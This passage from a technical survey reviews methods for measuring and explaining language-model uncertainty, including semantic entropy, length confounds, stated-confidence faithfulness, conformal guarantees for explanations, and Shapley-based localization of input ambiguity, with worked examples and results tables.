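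This takes little compute, but it leaves the rest of the trace unchanged. In the question about the American actress, replacing "Mia Sara" with "Robin Tunney" would leave in place whatever the model went on to write about Mia Sara. The choice of key tokens also relies on attention weights, which may not show what affected the answer. Sampling complete new answers avoids both problems but takes more compute.

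### Semantic entropy

Sampled answers often differ only in wording. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty*, ignores those differences. The calculation has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question.
3. Add up the probabilities within each group to get p(c), the probability of meaning c, and calculate the entropy over meanings, −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

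The question matters in step 2 because "Paris" alone doesn't state anything, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris". Entailment must hold in both directions because a more specific answer entails a vaguer one without meaning the same thing. A smaller language model judges each pair. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of these judgments by hand, 92.7% were right on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

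Many commercial models don't return probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore also use a version that replaces p(c) with the share of samples in each group. Suppose ten samples contain three wordings of "Paris" and one "Lyon":

| Answer | Samples | −p ln p, by wording | −p ln p, by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
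| "Paris" | 4 | 0.37 | 0.09 (all nine together) |
| "It's Paris" | 3 | 0.36 | |
| "The capital of France is Paris" | 2 | 0.32 | |
| "Lyon" | 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Entropy (from unrounded terms) | 10 | 1.28 | 0.33 |

Most of the 1.28 nats come from the choice between phrasings, which doesn't matter to anyone who wants to know the capital.

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of the entropy. If the model answers "Lyon" 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten samples is "Lyon", which makes the estimate zero, and a 26% chance that at least two are, which makes it 0.50 or more.

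Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model sometimes names the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar but incorrect one. They tested 30 combinations of models (LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral) and tasks, covering trivia, science, general knowledge and arithmetic. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, while entropy without grouping answers by meaning averaged 0.691. Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal state gave 0.687. The models are now old, but the result was stable from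 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

The grouping can separate answers that most readers would treat as the same. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the method measured uncertainty where most readers would see none. Whether such a difference should count depends on what the person asking needs to know.

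Labels such as SUPPORTS need no grouping, so ordinary entropy is enough for the green tea claim. Neither kind of entropy shows why the sampled answers disagree, although the answers may contain clues.

### Single claims in long answers

Two biographies of the same person rarely mean the same thing, because one may cover family and the other work. If all ten samples differed in this way, each would form its own group and the entropy would reach its maximum of ln 10 (2.30 nats), even if every statement were correct.

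Farquhar and colleagues therefore split a biography into factual claims and, for each claim, wrote questions that it would answer. They had the original model answer each question three times, calculated semantic entropy over those answers and the claim, and averaged the results across the claim's questions. On 150 claims that GPT-4 made about 21 people, this predicted errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. However, each question can produce only five different scores, because four answers can be grouped in only five patterns (all alike, three and one, two and two, two and two singles, or all different).

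*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes two other methods from 2024. LUQ, by Zhang and colleagues, samples several long answers and measures how much their individual statements agree. Claim-conditioned probability, by Fadeeva and colleagues, separates uncertainty about a claim from uncertainty about how to phrase it. If a biography says that someone was born in Leeds, the alternative "born in York" should lower confidence in that claim, but "a native of Leeds" should not, because it means the same thing.

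Work from 2025 and 2026 has moved toward reasoning traces, where uncertainty may arise at one step and not show in the final answer. Self-Certainty and DeepConf, which Braun and colleagues also describe, use the next-token probabilities along a trace to rank traces or filter out weak ones. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) summarizes how uncertainty changes over a trace using a few features, such as whether it rises or falls and how steadily. These features predicted whether the final answer was correct, with an AUROC of up to 0.807 across five models and two sets of math and logic questions.

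*SELFDOUBT* (2026) is meant for commercial reasoning models that don't return probabilities. It compares the amount of hedging in a reasoning trace with the amount of explicit self-checking. A trace with many doubts and no checks would count as less reliable than one in which the model follows each doubt with a check.

All of these need only one trace, so they take much less compute than sampling ten. But a reader can't tell from a score for a whole trace which of five statements in the answer to look up, so the claim-level methods are still better for that. *U-Space* itself locates doubt at individual tokens, using the model's internal state.

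### Scores that track length

According to Kuhn and colleagues, length normalization implicitly assumes that long and short answers are equally uncertain on average, which is sometimes roughly true and sometimes not.

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) tested this in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, using Llama 3.1 8B on translation, summarization and math problems. Uncertainty scores based on the probability of the whole output rose with length, as expected. Average token entropy and perplexity, which both divide by length, tended to fall as outputs got longer, so dividing by length overcorrected. Translation quality barely varied with length, so at least for translation, neither trend reflected real differences in reliability.

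Their remedy is to fit a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score u from the length L, then keep only the part that length doesn't explain:

corrected score = u − (αL + β)

Suppose the line for average token entropy is 0.70 − 0.002L, where L is the length in tokens. Before correction, a 100-token translation with a score of 0.50 looks more certain than a 50-token translation with a score of 0.58. Subtracting the line's predictions, 0.50 and 0.60, gives corrected scores of 0 and −0.02, so the shorter translation now looks more certain.

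On math problems, longer outputs were more often wrong, so removing the whole length trend would discard useful information. For such tasks, Vashurin and colleagues fit another line to the relation between length and quality and add back the part of the trend that reflects quality. This requires some examples with known answers. They report consistent improvements over the uncorrected scores, including scores already normalized for length.

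Answer length can also distort tests of these methods, as Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. Many studies grade an answer by its word overlap with a short reference answer. This marks down long answers even when they are right, so any uncertainty score that rises with length seems to predict errors well. Grading mistakes that correlate with an uncertainty score favor some methods over others, whereas random mistakes would pull every method's AUROC toward 0.5.

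Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty methods on four models and four datasets, using seven ways of grading the answers. Answer length alone was competitive with real uncertainty methods when answers were graded by word overlap, but it came last when they were graded by a language model, which agreed best with human annotators. Rankings of methods in older studies therefore need checking against the grading method used.

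### Length as a signal

In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) used the length of a reasoning model's trace alone as a measure of uncertainty, treating a longer trace as a sign of lower confidence. Across ten datasets, the average AUROC for trace length was within two or three points (on a scale of 100) of that for the model's stated confidence. They found the signal largely missing before reasoning training. Putting the two measures on the same scale and adding them gave the best result in 110 of 120 comparisons among the larger models.

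A likely reason is that long traces contain more words at which the model could have continued in several ways, such as "maybe" and "alternatively". These are the forking points that Bigelow and colleagues studied. For one 32-billion-parameter model, counting "maybe" alone gave an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia questions, the same as using trace length.

Difficulty might explain why longer traces are more often wrong, since hard questions produce both long traces and wrong answers. Devic and colleagues found that length still predicted errors among questions of similar difficulty, although their difficulty ratings came from GPT-4o. *ShorterBetter* (2025) avoids the need for ratings by comparing answers to the same problem, so difficulty can't explain any difference in their length. Two small DeepSeek models answered each of 150 math problems ten times. On problems with both right and wrong answers,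 the wrong ones were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other.

The training method might also be responsible. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, which encourages long wrong answers. When Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a variant without this division, the average AUROC of trace length still rose from 0.56 to 0.59, about as much as with ordinary GRPO. Both gains are small, so this run is better evidence about the effect of the penalty than about the strength of the signal.

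In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) disputes that reasoning training creates the signal. Althoubi used Qwen3 models whose thinking mode can be switched on or off without changing the weights. On open-ended math, length predicted errors equally well in both modes, and the strongest result in the study came from a model with no reasoning training. But the multiple-choice results matched those of Devic and colleagues, so Althoubi attributes the difference to the answer format.

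On some tasks, trace length is nearly useless for predicting performance. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found correlations below 0.2 between the two. Most models did slightly better with longer traces, so treating long traces as less reliable would have been wrong for those models.

People can use whatever signal length gives to decide which answers to check. To explain the model's uncertainty, they need to know what a score adds once length is known, because knowing that a trace was long doesn't identify any passage or missing fact. Comparing answers of similar length, as Braun and colleagues do, is a reasonable minimum.

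### Agreement on a wrong answer

A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it in every sample, so semantic entropy will be near zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't help with such systematic errors.

Tan and colleagues measured the problem in 2025 by separating errors that the model repeated in all fifteen samples from errors that varied. According to Althoubi, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on the varying errors and 0.46 on the repeated ones. The lower score is almost unavoidable, because an error that appears in every sample has almost no entropy by definition. The frequency of these repeated errors matters more, and Tan and colleagues found that it stayed the same or rose as models grew.

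They can be common on hard questions. In a 2026 study by Ding, also reported by Althoubi, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on difficult science questions when more than 80% of its samples agreed. Some of that agreement was about position. Shuffling the answer options lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, which suggests that the model partly favored certain letters. (The data came from students' course projects, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

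Althoubi's own experiment tested whether reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. Two Qwen3 models answered questions from five benchmarks eight times each, with thinking mode on and off. For each question, Althoubi calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers are the same:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)], summed over the wrong answers a

Here n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ is the number that gave answer a. If three of five wrong samples give the same answer and the other two each give a different one, C is 6/20, or 0.3. If all five agree, C is 1.

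Thinking mode raised the average in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. For the smaller model, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of math problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on the science questions. A model in thinking mode makes fewer mistakes, and those that remain may be on questions with one tempting wrong answer. To check whether this explained the increase, Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. The increase remained in all nine combinations with enough data, and its median was almost unchanged (0.124 instead of 0.133).

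Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average, so agreement among samples is not necessarily a worse guide overall. But when a reasoning model is wrong, its samples are more likely to be wrong together, so five identical answers give a user less reason to rule out an error than they would from a model that doesn't reason.

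Answer probabilities don't fix this. For the smaller Qwen3 model, higher probabilities tended to accompany correct answers when thinking mode was off and wrong answers when it was on. Althoubi also tested seven ways of giving confident samples more weight in a vote, on eight models and five benchmarks, and none reliably beat a simple majority vote.

### Stated confidence

Asking a model how confident it is takes one run, while sampling ten answers takes ten. Its stated confidence can be checked against the facts, which tests calibration, or against the model's other behavior, which tests faithfulness. If a model answers "Paris" in half of its samples and "Lyon" in the other half, without hedging either answer, its stated confidence is unfaithful even when the answer is correct.

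In 2024, Yona, Aharoni and Geva introduced a measure that compares how decisively an answer asserts a claim with how consistently the model's other sampled answers support it. A flat assertion scores 1 for decisiveness, so if only 60% of the samples support it, the gap is 0.4. Heavy hedging on a claim that every sample supports also counts as a failure. Models at the time did poorly, often stating answers firmly when their samples disagreed.

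How faithfully a model appears to express its confidence depends on how that confidence is estimated. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) scored the same traces from two reasoning models with three different estimators. The estimator based on agreement among samples usually gave lower and more scattered faithfulness scores than the other two, and the choice of estimator mattered more than the length of the trace. A claim that a model expresses its confidence faithfully therefore means little without the name of the estimator.

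#### What prompting and training have changed

Devic and colleagues tried three prompts to elicit a model's confidence, asking for a phrase such as "Highly Likely", a number from 0 to 100, or the model's top five guesses. They warn that the results depend strongly on the wording, and a better prompt may exist.

Training has improved models' stated confidence in some cases. According to Li and colleagues, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 in 2022 to state well-calibrated confidence in words. Reasoning training, which doesn't target confidence directly, has had mixed effects. In a study by Devic and colleagues, each of the four larger reasoning models stated confidence that separated right from wrong answers better than the model it came from. But when Devic and colleagues briefly trained a 7-billion-parameter model on math with reinforcement learning, the AUROC of its stated confidence fell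 from 0.62 to 0.56 or 0.57.

Studies of calibration disagree as well. Yoon and colleagues (cited by Devic and colleagues) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than their predecessors, but Mei and colleagues (cited by Althoubi) found that deeper reasoning made such models more overconfident. AUROC can't settle this because it depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 20 points to all of a calibrated model's confidence ratings would make it overconfident without changing its AUROC. Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful ratings either. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help users choose which answers to check.

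Hedges inside a trace also carry some information. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared right and wrong traces after adjusting for length, question and model. On one puzzle task, wrong traces had about 0.4 more hedges per 1,000 characters. On another task, the estimated difference was larger but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The density of self-corrections did not reliably differ between right and wrong traces on either task. Counting hedges is therefore a reasonable way to flag doubtful answers on some tasks, but the difference is small for someone reading a single trace, even before considering how readers react to hedges.

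#### Confidence in words and in probabilities

A model's stated confidence might still be informative when it doesn't match the model's sampled answers. Braun and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues that distinguishes the confidence reflected in a model's output probabilities from the confidence the model can put into words. Stated confidence predicted whether the model would abstain from answering, independently of the confidence reflected in its probabilities.

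Suppose a model answers two questions and puts 90% of its probability on its answer to each, but reports 90% confidence in the first answer and 50% in the second. A test that treats the probabilities as the truth would count the 50% as a mistake. But if the model is also more likely to decline the second question, the 50% describes its behavior better than the probability does. It is therefore doubtful that any single estimator can serve as the standard for faithful confidence. However, the finding shows only that reported confidence predicts abstention, and something else in the model could influence both.

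### Uncertainty about the explanation

A model's reasons can also be uncertain, since it can give the same answer in every sample but a different reason each time.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) first asked models to rate their confidence in their own explanations. Three OpenAI models, up to GPT-4, answered math and commonsense questions and rated their confidence in either a list of important words or the steps of a reasoning trace. The average rating was 94.46%. In one example, a model worked out how many peaches Steven has, then assigned 60% of the importance to the word "peaches" and 20% each to "Jake" and "Steven". It gave no weight to the numbers or to "fewer", and rated its overall confidence at 100%.

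They then measured stability in two ways, by paraphrasing the question ten times and by sampling five explanations of the original question. The agreement between two traces is the share of their combined steps that have a match in the other trace. If one trace has three steps, two of which match the two steps of the other, the agreement is (2 + 2)/5, or 0.8. The agreement between two word lists is the share of the top three words that have the same rank in both. This is strict, since "fewer, 11, 17" and "fewer, 17, 11" agree on only one word in three.

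Explanations of correct answers were more stable than explanations of wrong ones. Tanneru and colleagues also report that stable explanations tend to be more faithful, and they suggest using stability as a test of faithfulness. The evidence for this is thin. For traces, they report only averages for one model on five datasets, and the expected pattern appears on four. For word lists, they tested faithfulness by replacing the important words with synonyms and checking whether the new list contained the synonyms in the same positions. This also measures stability under a small change, so some correlation is almost guaranteed.

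Stable explanations can also be wrong in the same way each time. If a model always favors the first passage in its input, yet always writes in its explanations that the larger trial deserves more weight, those explanations will be stable but unfaithful. Low stability is more informative, because explanations that give incompatible reasons for the same answer can't all be right unless the model reached that answer in different ways.

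### What a statistical guarantee covers

Li and Huai (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models for Question Answering*, offer a guarantee instead of a score. They work with medical questions for which human annotators have marked the essential words. The procedure adapts conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past examples to set a threshold with a known error rate:

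1. Have the model give every word in a question an importance score between 0 and 1.
2. Keep the words that score at least 1 − λ. A larger λ keeps more words.
3. On n calibration questions, measure the average share of human-marked words that the method misses.
4. Choose the smallest λ for which that average is at most α − (1 − α)/n, where α is the risk one is willing to accept.

On a new question, the expected share of missed words is then at most α. With α = 0.45 and 1,000 calibration questions, the average share missed on those questions must be no higher than 0.449. In tests with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the method stayed within its limits. On one dataset, it missed 44% of the marked words when the limit was 45%. On another, it kept about three words per question at the same limit.

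The theorem requires the new question to be exchangeable with the calibration questions, which roughly means that it comes from the same mix of questions. Typing errors or a different hospital's phrasing could break this condition. Li and Huai therefore add a version that gives each word the highest score it receives in any variant made by replacing up to a set number of words with synonyms. This extends the guarantee only to these synonym replacements.

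Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee only limits the average share of annotator-marked words that the explanation misses. Li and Huai tested risk levels of 0.45 and 0.8, which allow it to miss nearly half, or four fifths, of those words on average. Because the average is taken over questions, the method may find every marked word in one question and none in the next. The theorem does not limit how many unmarked words the explanation includes, although Li and Huai say in their conclusion that it does. If a model gave every word a score of 1, the method would keep the entire question and miss nothing.

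The guarantee concerns what people considered essential, and it holds however badly the importance scores reflect the model's computation, which Li and Huai present as a strength. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, it is a guarantee about plausibility. The same mathematics would work with other labels. For example, one could mark the words whose deletion changed the model's answer and limit the share of them that an explanation misses. This would give a statistical guarantee about one kind of faithfulness, though it would miss redundant words for the same reason that leave-one-out scores do.

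## Experiments that locate the source of uncertainty

Sampling several answers can show that a model is unsure, but not which part of the input causes the uncertainty, or whether the input causes it at all. To find the cause, researchers change the input and measure whether the uncertainty changes, or examine how the answers disagree.

### Words that count against the answer

The simplest approach reuses an ordinary explanation of the model's prediction. Attribution methods give a word a negative score when deleting it makes the predicted label more likely. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations*, Chen, Du and Ji (2022) call these uncertain words. In one example, a sentiment classifier predicted POSITIVE with 69% confidence. Deleting "dreadful" and "hard", the two words with the most negative scores, raised its confidence to 93%.

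They tested this on calibrated BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, using 1,000 texts each from sets of film reviews, online comments and senators' tweets. Deleting the words with the most negative scores, ten from each review and five from each shorter text, generally raised the model's confidence. Shapley values were better than leave-one-out scores for finding such words. Some uncertain words for one label were strong evidence for the other, such as "great" in a review that the model classified as negative. Negations such as "not" were also prominent among the uncertain words, but not among the words that supported a label.

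With more than two labels, however, a model's uncertainty can change while its confidence in the top label stays the same. Suppose deleting a sentence changes the probabilities of SUPPORTS, REFUTES and NEUTRAL from 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The entropy falls from 1.04 to 0.94 nats, but the sentence gets a leave-one-out score of zero because the probability of SUPPORTS hasn't changed.

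The deletion test also resembles the method, since leave-one-out selects words because deleting them raises confidence. The test mainly compares the shortened text with the original, not with randomly shortened text, although Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which shortening an input tended to raise confidence. More fundamentally, deletion finds only causes that are present in the text. If a review is hard to classify because it barely expresses an opinion, there may be no word to delete.

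### Attributing an uncertainty score to tokens

*XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) attributes the uncertainty score to the input tokens. It works with classifiers that can assign probability to a set of answers without dividing it among them. Suppose such a classifier puts 0.1 on answer B, 0.1 on answer C, and 0.8 on "B or C". The probability of C is then between 0.1 and 0.9. The difference, 0.8, is the credal width of C, which is meant to represent uncertainty due to limited training data.

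XU-RS uses Expected Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, to divide this width among the tokens. The baselines here are other medical exam questions. On 100 questions per model, setting the top-ranked token's embedding to zero changed the width more than doing the same to random tokens, by an average of 0.038 for SmolLM3-3B and 0.045 for Llama-2-7B on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranking scores have no sign, so they don't show whether a token raised or lowered the width.

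The width also predicted errors fairly weakly, with an AUROC of 0.634 for SmolLM3 and 0.598 for Llama. The probability of the chosen answer did better, at 0.680 and 0.671.

The paper's warnings about numerical errors may be more useful than its results. On four synthetic questions, the calculation had not converged, even though increasing the number of samples barely changed the token rankings (median correlation 0.995). The contributions missed the total they should add up to by a median of 0.065, and their values differed by about 16% between the runs.

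Checking that the attributions add up to the total difference doesn't catch every problem either. Achara and colleagues compared a prompt that included a decisive test result with the same prompt without it. In one case, the test result lowered the width by 0.479. Calculating attributions required aligning the two prompts token by token, which changed the baseline so much that the difference became an increase of 0.003. The attributions added up to that increase almost exactly, so they passed the check even though they explained the wrong difference. Evaluating the baseline before and after alignment reveals this problem without calculating any attributions.

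### Clarifying the input

Finding the tokens that affect an uncertainty score doesn't establish whether the input is ambiguous or the model lacks knowledge. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, try to separate these causes by adding text instead of deleting it:

1. A language model writes several clarifications of the input, such as "'This country' refers to the US."
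2. The model under study answers each clarified version several times.
3. The total uncertainty is the entropy of all the answers pooled together.
4. The part that remains after clarification is the average entropy within each version. The rest is input-induced.

As a formula,

H(Y) = I(Y; C) + average of H(Y | c) over the clarifications c

where Y is the answer and C the clarification. The mutual information I(Y; C) measures how much the answer depends on which clarification the model receives.

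Suppose the claim is "Tea lowers blood pressure", and "tea" is equally likely to mean green or black tea. The model always answers SUPPORTS for green tea, but splits evenly between REFUTES and NEUTRAL for black tea. The pooled probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which have an entropy of 1.5 bits. (One bit is the entropy of a fair coin toss, or 0.69 nats.) After clarification, the entropy is 0 bits for green tea and 1 bit for black tea, an average of 0.5 bits. The ambiguity therefore accounts for the remaining 1 bit.

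Hou and colleagues say that attributing the remaining 0.5 bits to missing knowledge requires assuming that input ambiguity is the only source of irreducible uncertainty. Two conflicting trials of black tea could also produce those 0.5 bits, even in a model that knows everything relevant about tea.

They tested the method with GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which some questions have several valid interpretations. The input-induced part of the uncertainty distinguished ambiguous from unambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy. On AmbigInst, a set of instructions whose ambiguities are more explicit, the scores were 0.813 and 0.660.

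Finding the right clarifications seems to be the main difficulty. With the clarifications supplied by the datasets, the AUROC for detecting ambiguity rose to 0.898 on AmbigQA and 0.967 on AmbigInst. Some ambiguities are easy to overlook. For example, the answer to "What is the lowest # on the FM dial" depends on the country. These scores are best treated as an upper limit, because a user who already had the right clarifications would not need to detect the ambiguity.

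### Dividing the uncertainty between phrases

A single number for the input-induced part doesn't show the user which phrase to clarify. In *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026) divide it among phrases with a method called ShaQ:

1. A language model marks the ambiguous spans in the input.
2. A language model writes several clarifications for each span separately.
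3. The model under study answers the input several times under every combination of clarifications.
4. A language model groups all the answers by meaning.
5. Each span receives a Shapley value, its share of the reduction in entropy from clarifying all the spans.

One of their examples is "How tall is the tallest building in the city?" Suppose "how tall" could mean meters or floors, "the city" could mean Chicago or Toronto, and all four combinations are equally likely. If the model gives a different answer to each combination and is certain of each answer, the entropy is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Clarifying either span leaves two equally likely answers, so the entropy falls to 1 bit, and clarifying the other span lowers it to zero. Each span therefore accounts for 1 bit, regardless of which is clarified first.

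Suppose instead that the answer is "yes" when the readings of two spans match and "no" when they don't. The total is now 1 bit. Clarifying either span first removes no uncertainty, because "yes" and "no" are still equally likely. Clarifying the other then removes the whole bit. Each span's Shapley value is 0.5 bits. Leave-one-out scores, which measure the effect of clarifying each span last, would be 1 bit each, adding up to twice the total.

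ShaQ can detect spans that matter only together, but not spans whose clarifications are redundant. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a man in a suit walks into "the bank", and the question is whether he wanted to make a deposit. If the man is a bank robber, "bank" can hardly mean a riverbank, so clarifying one span should partly clarify the other. But ShaQ generates the clarifications for each span independently and gives every combination equal weight, including a bank robber at a riverbank. Treating the clarifications as independent means that learning one can never reduce the average information that another provides. Lee and colleagues suggest filtering out inconsistent combinations in future work.

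The number of combinations also grows quickly. With three clarifications per span and five answers per combination, as in their experiments, two spans require 45 answers and four require 405.

#### Results on AmbigQA and AmbiEnt

Lee and colleagues compared ShaQ with input clarification on AmbigQA and on AmbiEnt, a dataset of sentence pairs whose relation can depend on how one reads them. The table gives the AUROC for detecting ambiguous inputs.

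| Dataset | Model | Input clarification | ShaQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | GPT-4 | 0.607 | 0.658 |
| AmbigQA | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.646 | 0.636 |
| AmbigQA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.634 | 0.642 |
| AmbigQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.648 |
| AmbiEnt | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.554 | 0.777 |
| AmbiEnt | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.507 | 0.720 |
| AmbiEnt | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.513 | 0.765 |

ShaQ had a large advantage on AmbiEnt, although the test set has only 150 examples. On AmbigQA the differences were small, and input clarification did better with GPT-5.4-mini. Input clarification also scored lower on AmbigQA here than in the original study. One possible reason is that Hou and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 16 most similar questions as examples when it wrote clarifications, while Lee and colleagues used the same three examples for every question.

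These tests evaluate ShaQ's estimate of the total input-induced uncertainty, but not how ShaQ divides it among spans, because neither dataset provides reference scores for individual spans. The Shapley values add up to the same quantity that input clarification estimates as a single number, so ShaQ's better detection probably comes from looking for ambiguous spans before writing clarifications.

Sampling only five answers per combination also introduces error. Suppose a question is perfectly clear, but the model sometimes gives one answer and sometimes another because it lacks a fact. With five answers to each of three clarifications, the mix of answers will differ somewhat between clarifications by chance, and the formula will count an average of about 0.12 bits as input-induced uncertainty. A small amount of measured ambiguity may therefore be due to missing knowledge.

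In a more practical test, a language model played a user who revises ambiguous AmbigQA questions with feedback from one of the methods. With ShaQ's feedback, the entropy fell by 0.039 and the user changed an average of 5.5 words. With semantic entropy, it fell by 0.033 and the user changed 6.5 words. With input clarification, it rose by 0.063. The effects are small, but it makes sense that a user who knows which phrase is unclear would need to change less.

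#### Medical conversations

Lee and colleagues also tried ShaQ on MediTOD, a set of staged interviews in which medical professionals play both doctor and patient. At each turn, GPT-4.1 received only the conversation so far. ShaQ marked "pretty dark" in a description of phlegm, and the doctor next asked whether there was blood in it. It also marked ambiguous phrases in the doctors' questions, such as "anybody in the home", which might include visitors.

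The results are selected examples. They show that ShaQ can find phrases a doctor would want to clarify, but they don't measure how many such phrases it misses or how often it interrupts unnecessarily.

### What disagreeing answers have in common

Sampled answers often include reasons, which may indicate why the answers disagree. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" Some answers name Robert Borden and add that he served until July, while others name Arthur Meighen and add that he took office in July. The model evidently has the relevant facts, but the question is ambiguous because Canada had two prime ministers that year.

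Another question is about which energy transformations occur in a battery-operated flashlight. Five of ten answers start with electrical energy and five with chemical energy. This question is clear, but some answers overlook that a battery stores chemical energy.

To automate this diagnosis, Nan and colleagues sample ten answers per question and keep the questions whose answers have high entropy. A second model, o1-mini, then reads the ten answers and attributes the disagreement to ambiguity, missing knowledge or both. The prompt presents the answers as coming from someone called Tom, because earlier work suggests that models judge other people's answers more reliably than their own. If knowledge is missing, the second model also names the missing fact.

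They checked the labels by clarifying the questions and sampling new answers from Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5. Uncertainty fell considerably for questions labeled ambiguous and changed little for those labeled as missing knowledge. This is a better test of the labels than agreement with human annotators would be, because a question that people find ambiguous may not make the model uncertain. A next step would be to supply the missing facts and see whether uncertainty falls for the questions labeled as missing knowledge.

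The reasons in the first model's answers may be fabricated, in which case the second model might identify a knowledge gap unrelated to the disagreement. The second model must also have learned the missing fact, and it does not detect errors that the first model repeats in every sample.

### Changing the wording, the model or the sampling

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, test separately for three possible causes of uncertainty. For input ambiguity, they compute semantic entropy over answers to five paraphrases of the question. For knowledge gaps, they compute it over answers from five differently fine-tuned versions of the model, and for decoding randomness, over five random samples from one model. They don't treat the three scores as parts of a total, because the causes can affect one another.

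On trivia questions with Gemma 3 27B, variation across paraphrases predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.761, compared with 0.636 for variation across samples. Variation across model versions was no better than chance, at 0.498. The last result is surprising because missing knowledge presumably causes many trivia errors, but all five versions started from the same model and were trained on the same additional data, so they probably lacked many of the same facts and made the same mistakes.

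The paraphrase test can miss ambiguity in a question, because a paraphrase that preserves the meaning also preserves the ambiguity. For example, "What was Walter Matthau's first movie?" could refer to his first credited role or his first appearance on screen. If the model always assumes the same interpretation, its answers to the paraphrases will agree and the score will be zero. The test measures sensitivity to wording, which is useful to know but isn't the same as input-induced uncertainty.

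### Conflicts between passages

None of these methods has a category for evidence that conflicts. CLUE, which Sun and colleagues presented at the language-processing conference ACL in 2026, is designed for such cases. It explains why a model is uncertain about a claim:

1. Calculate the entropy over SUPPORTS, REFUTES and NEUTRAL.
2. Use attention weights to extract span pairs that link the claim to each passage and the passages to each other.
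3. Have GPT-4o label each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
4. Put the three highest-scoring pairs and their labels into the prompt.
5. Have the model state its verdict and explain how these pairs affect its confidence.

For the green tea claim, one pair might be "blood pressure fell" and "showed no difference", labeled "disagree". The explanation could then be, "I lean toward SUPPORTS because blood pressure fell in the first trial, but the second showed no difference, which lowers my confidence."

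A second version of CLUE also steers the model's attention toward the selected spans while it writes. In 100 attention heads, it multiplies the weights on all other tokens by 0.01 and rescales the weights so they add up to 1 again. If a head gave the selected spans 20% of its attention, it now gives them 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.008), or 96%. Sun and colleagues choose the heads that change the entropy most when disabled.

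#### Testing the explanations with Entropy-CCT

Sun and colleagues evaluate these explanations with Entropy-CCT. It works like Siegel and colleagues' correlational test, but measures the effect of each inserted word by the absolute change in entropy, Δu. The score is the correlation between Δu and whether the explanation mentions the word:

r = [(mean Δu when mentioned − mean Δu when not mentioned) / SD(Δu)] × √(p(1 − p))

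Here SD is the standard deviation, and p is the share of inserted words that the explanations mention. A positive score means the explanations tend to mention the words that had a larger effect on the uncertainty.

The table shows results for 600 claims from each of two datasets, HealthVer (health claims and scientific abstracts) and DRUID (claims and web documents), with 12 insertions per claim. With the baseline prompt, the model must find the important spans by itself.

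| Dataset | Model | Baseline | CLUE | CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthVer | Qwen2.5-14B | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| HealthVer | OLMo-2-13B | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| HealthVer | Gemma-2-9B | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| DRUID | Qwen2.5-14B | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| DRUID | OLMo-2-13B | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
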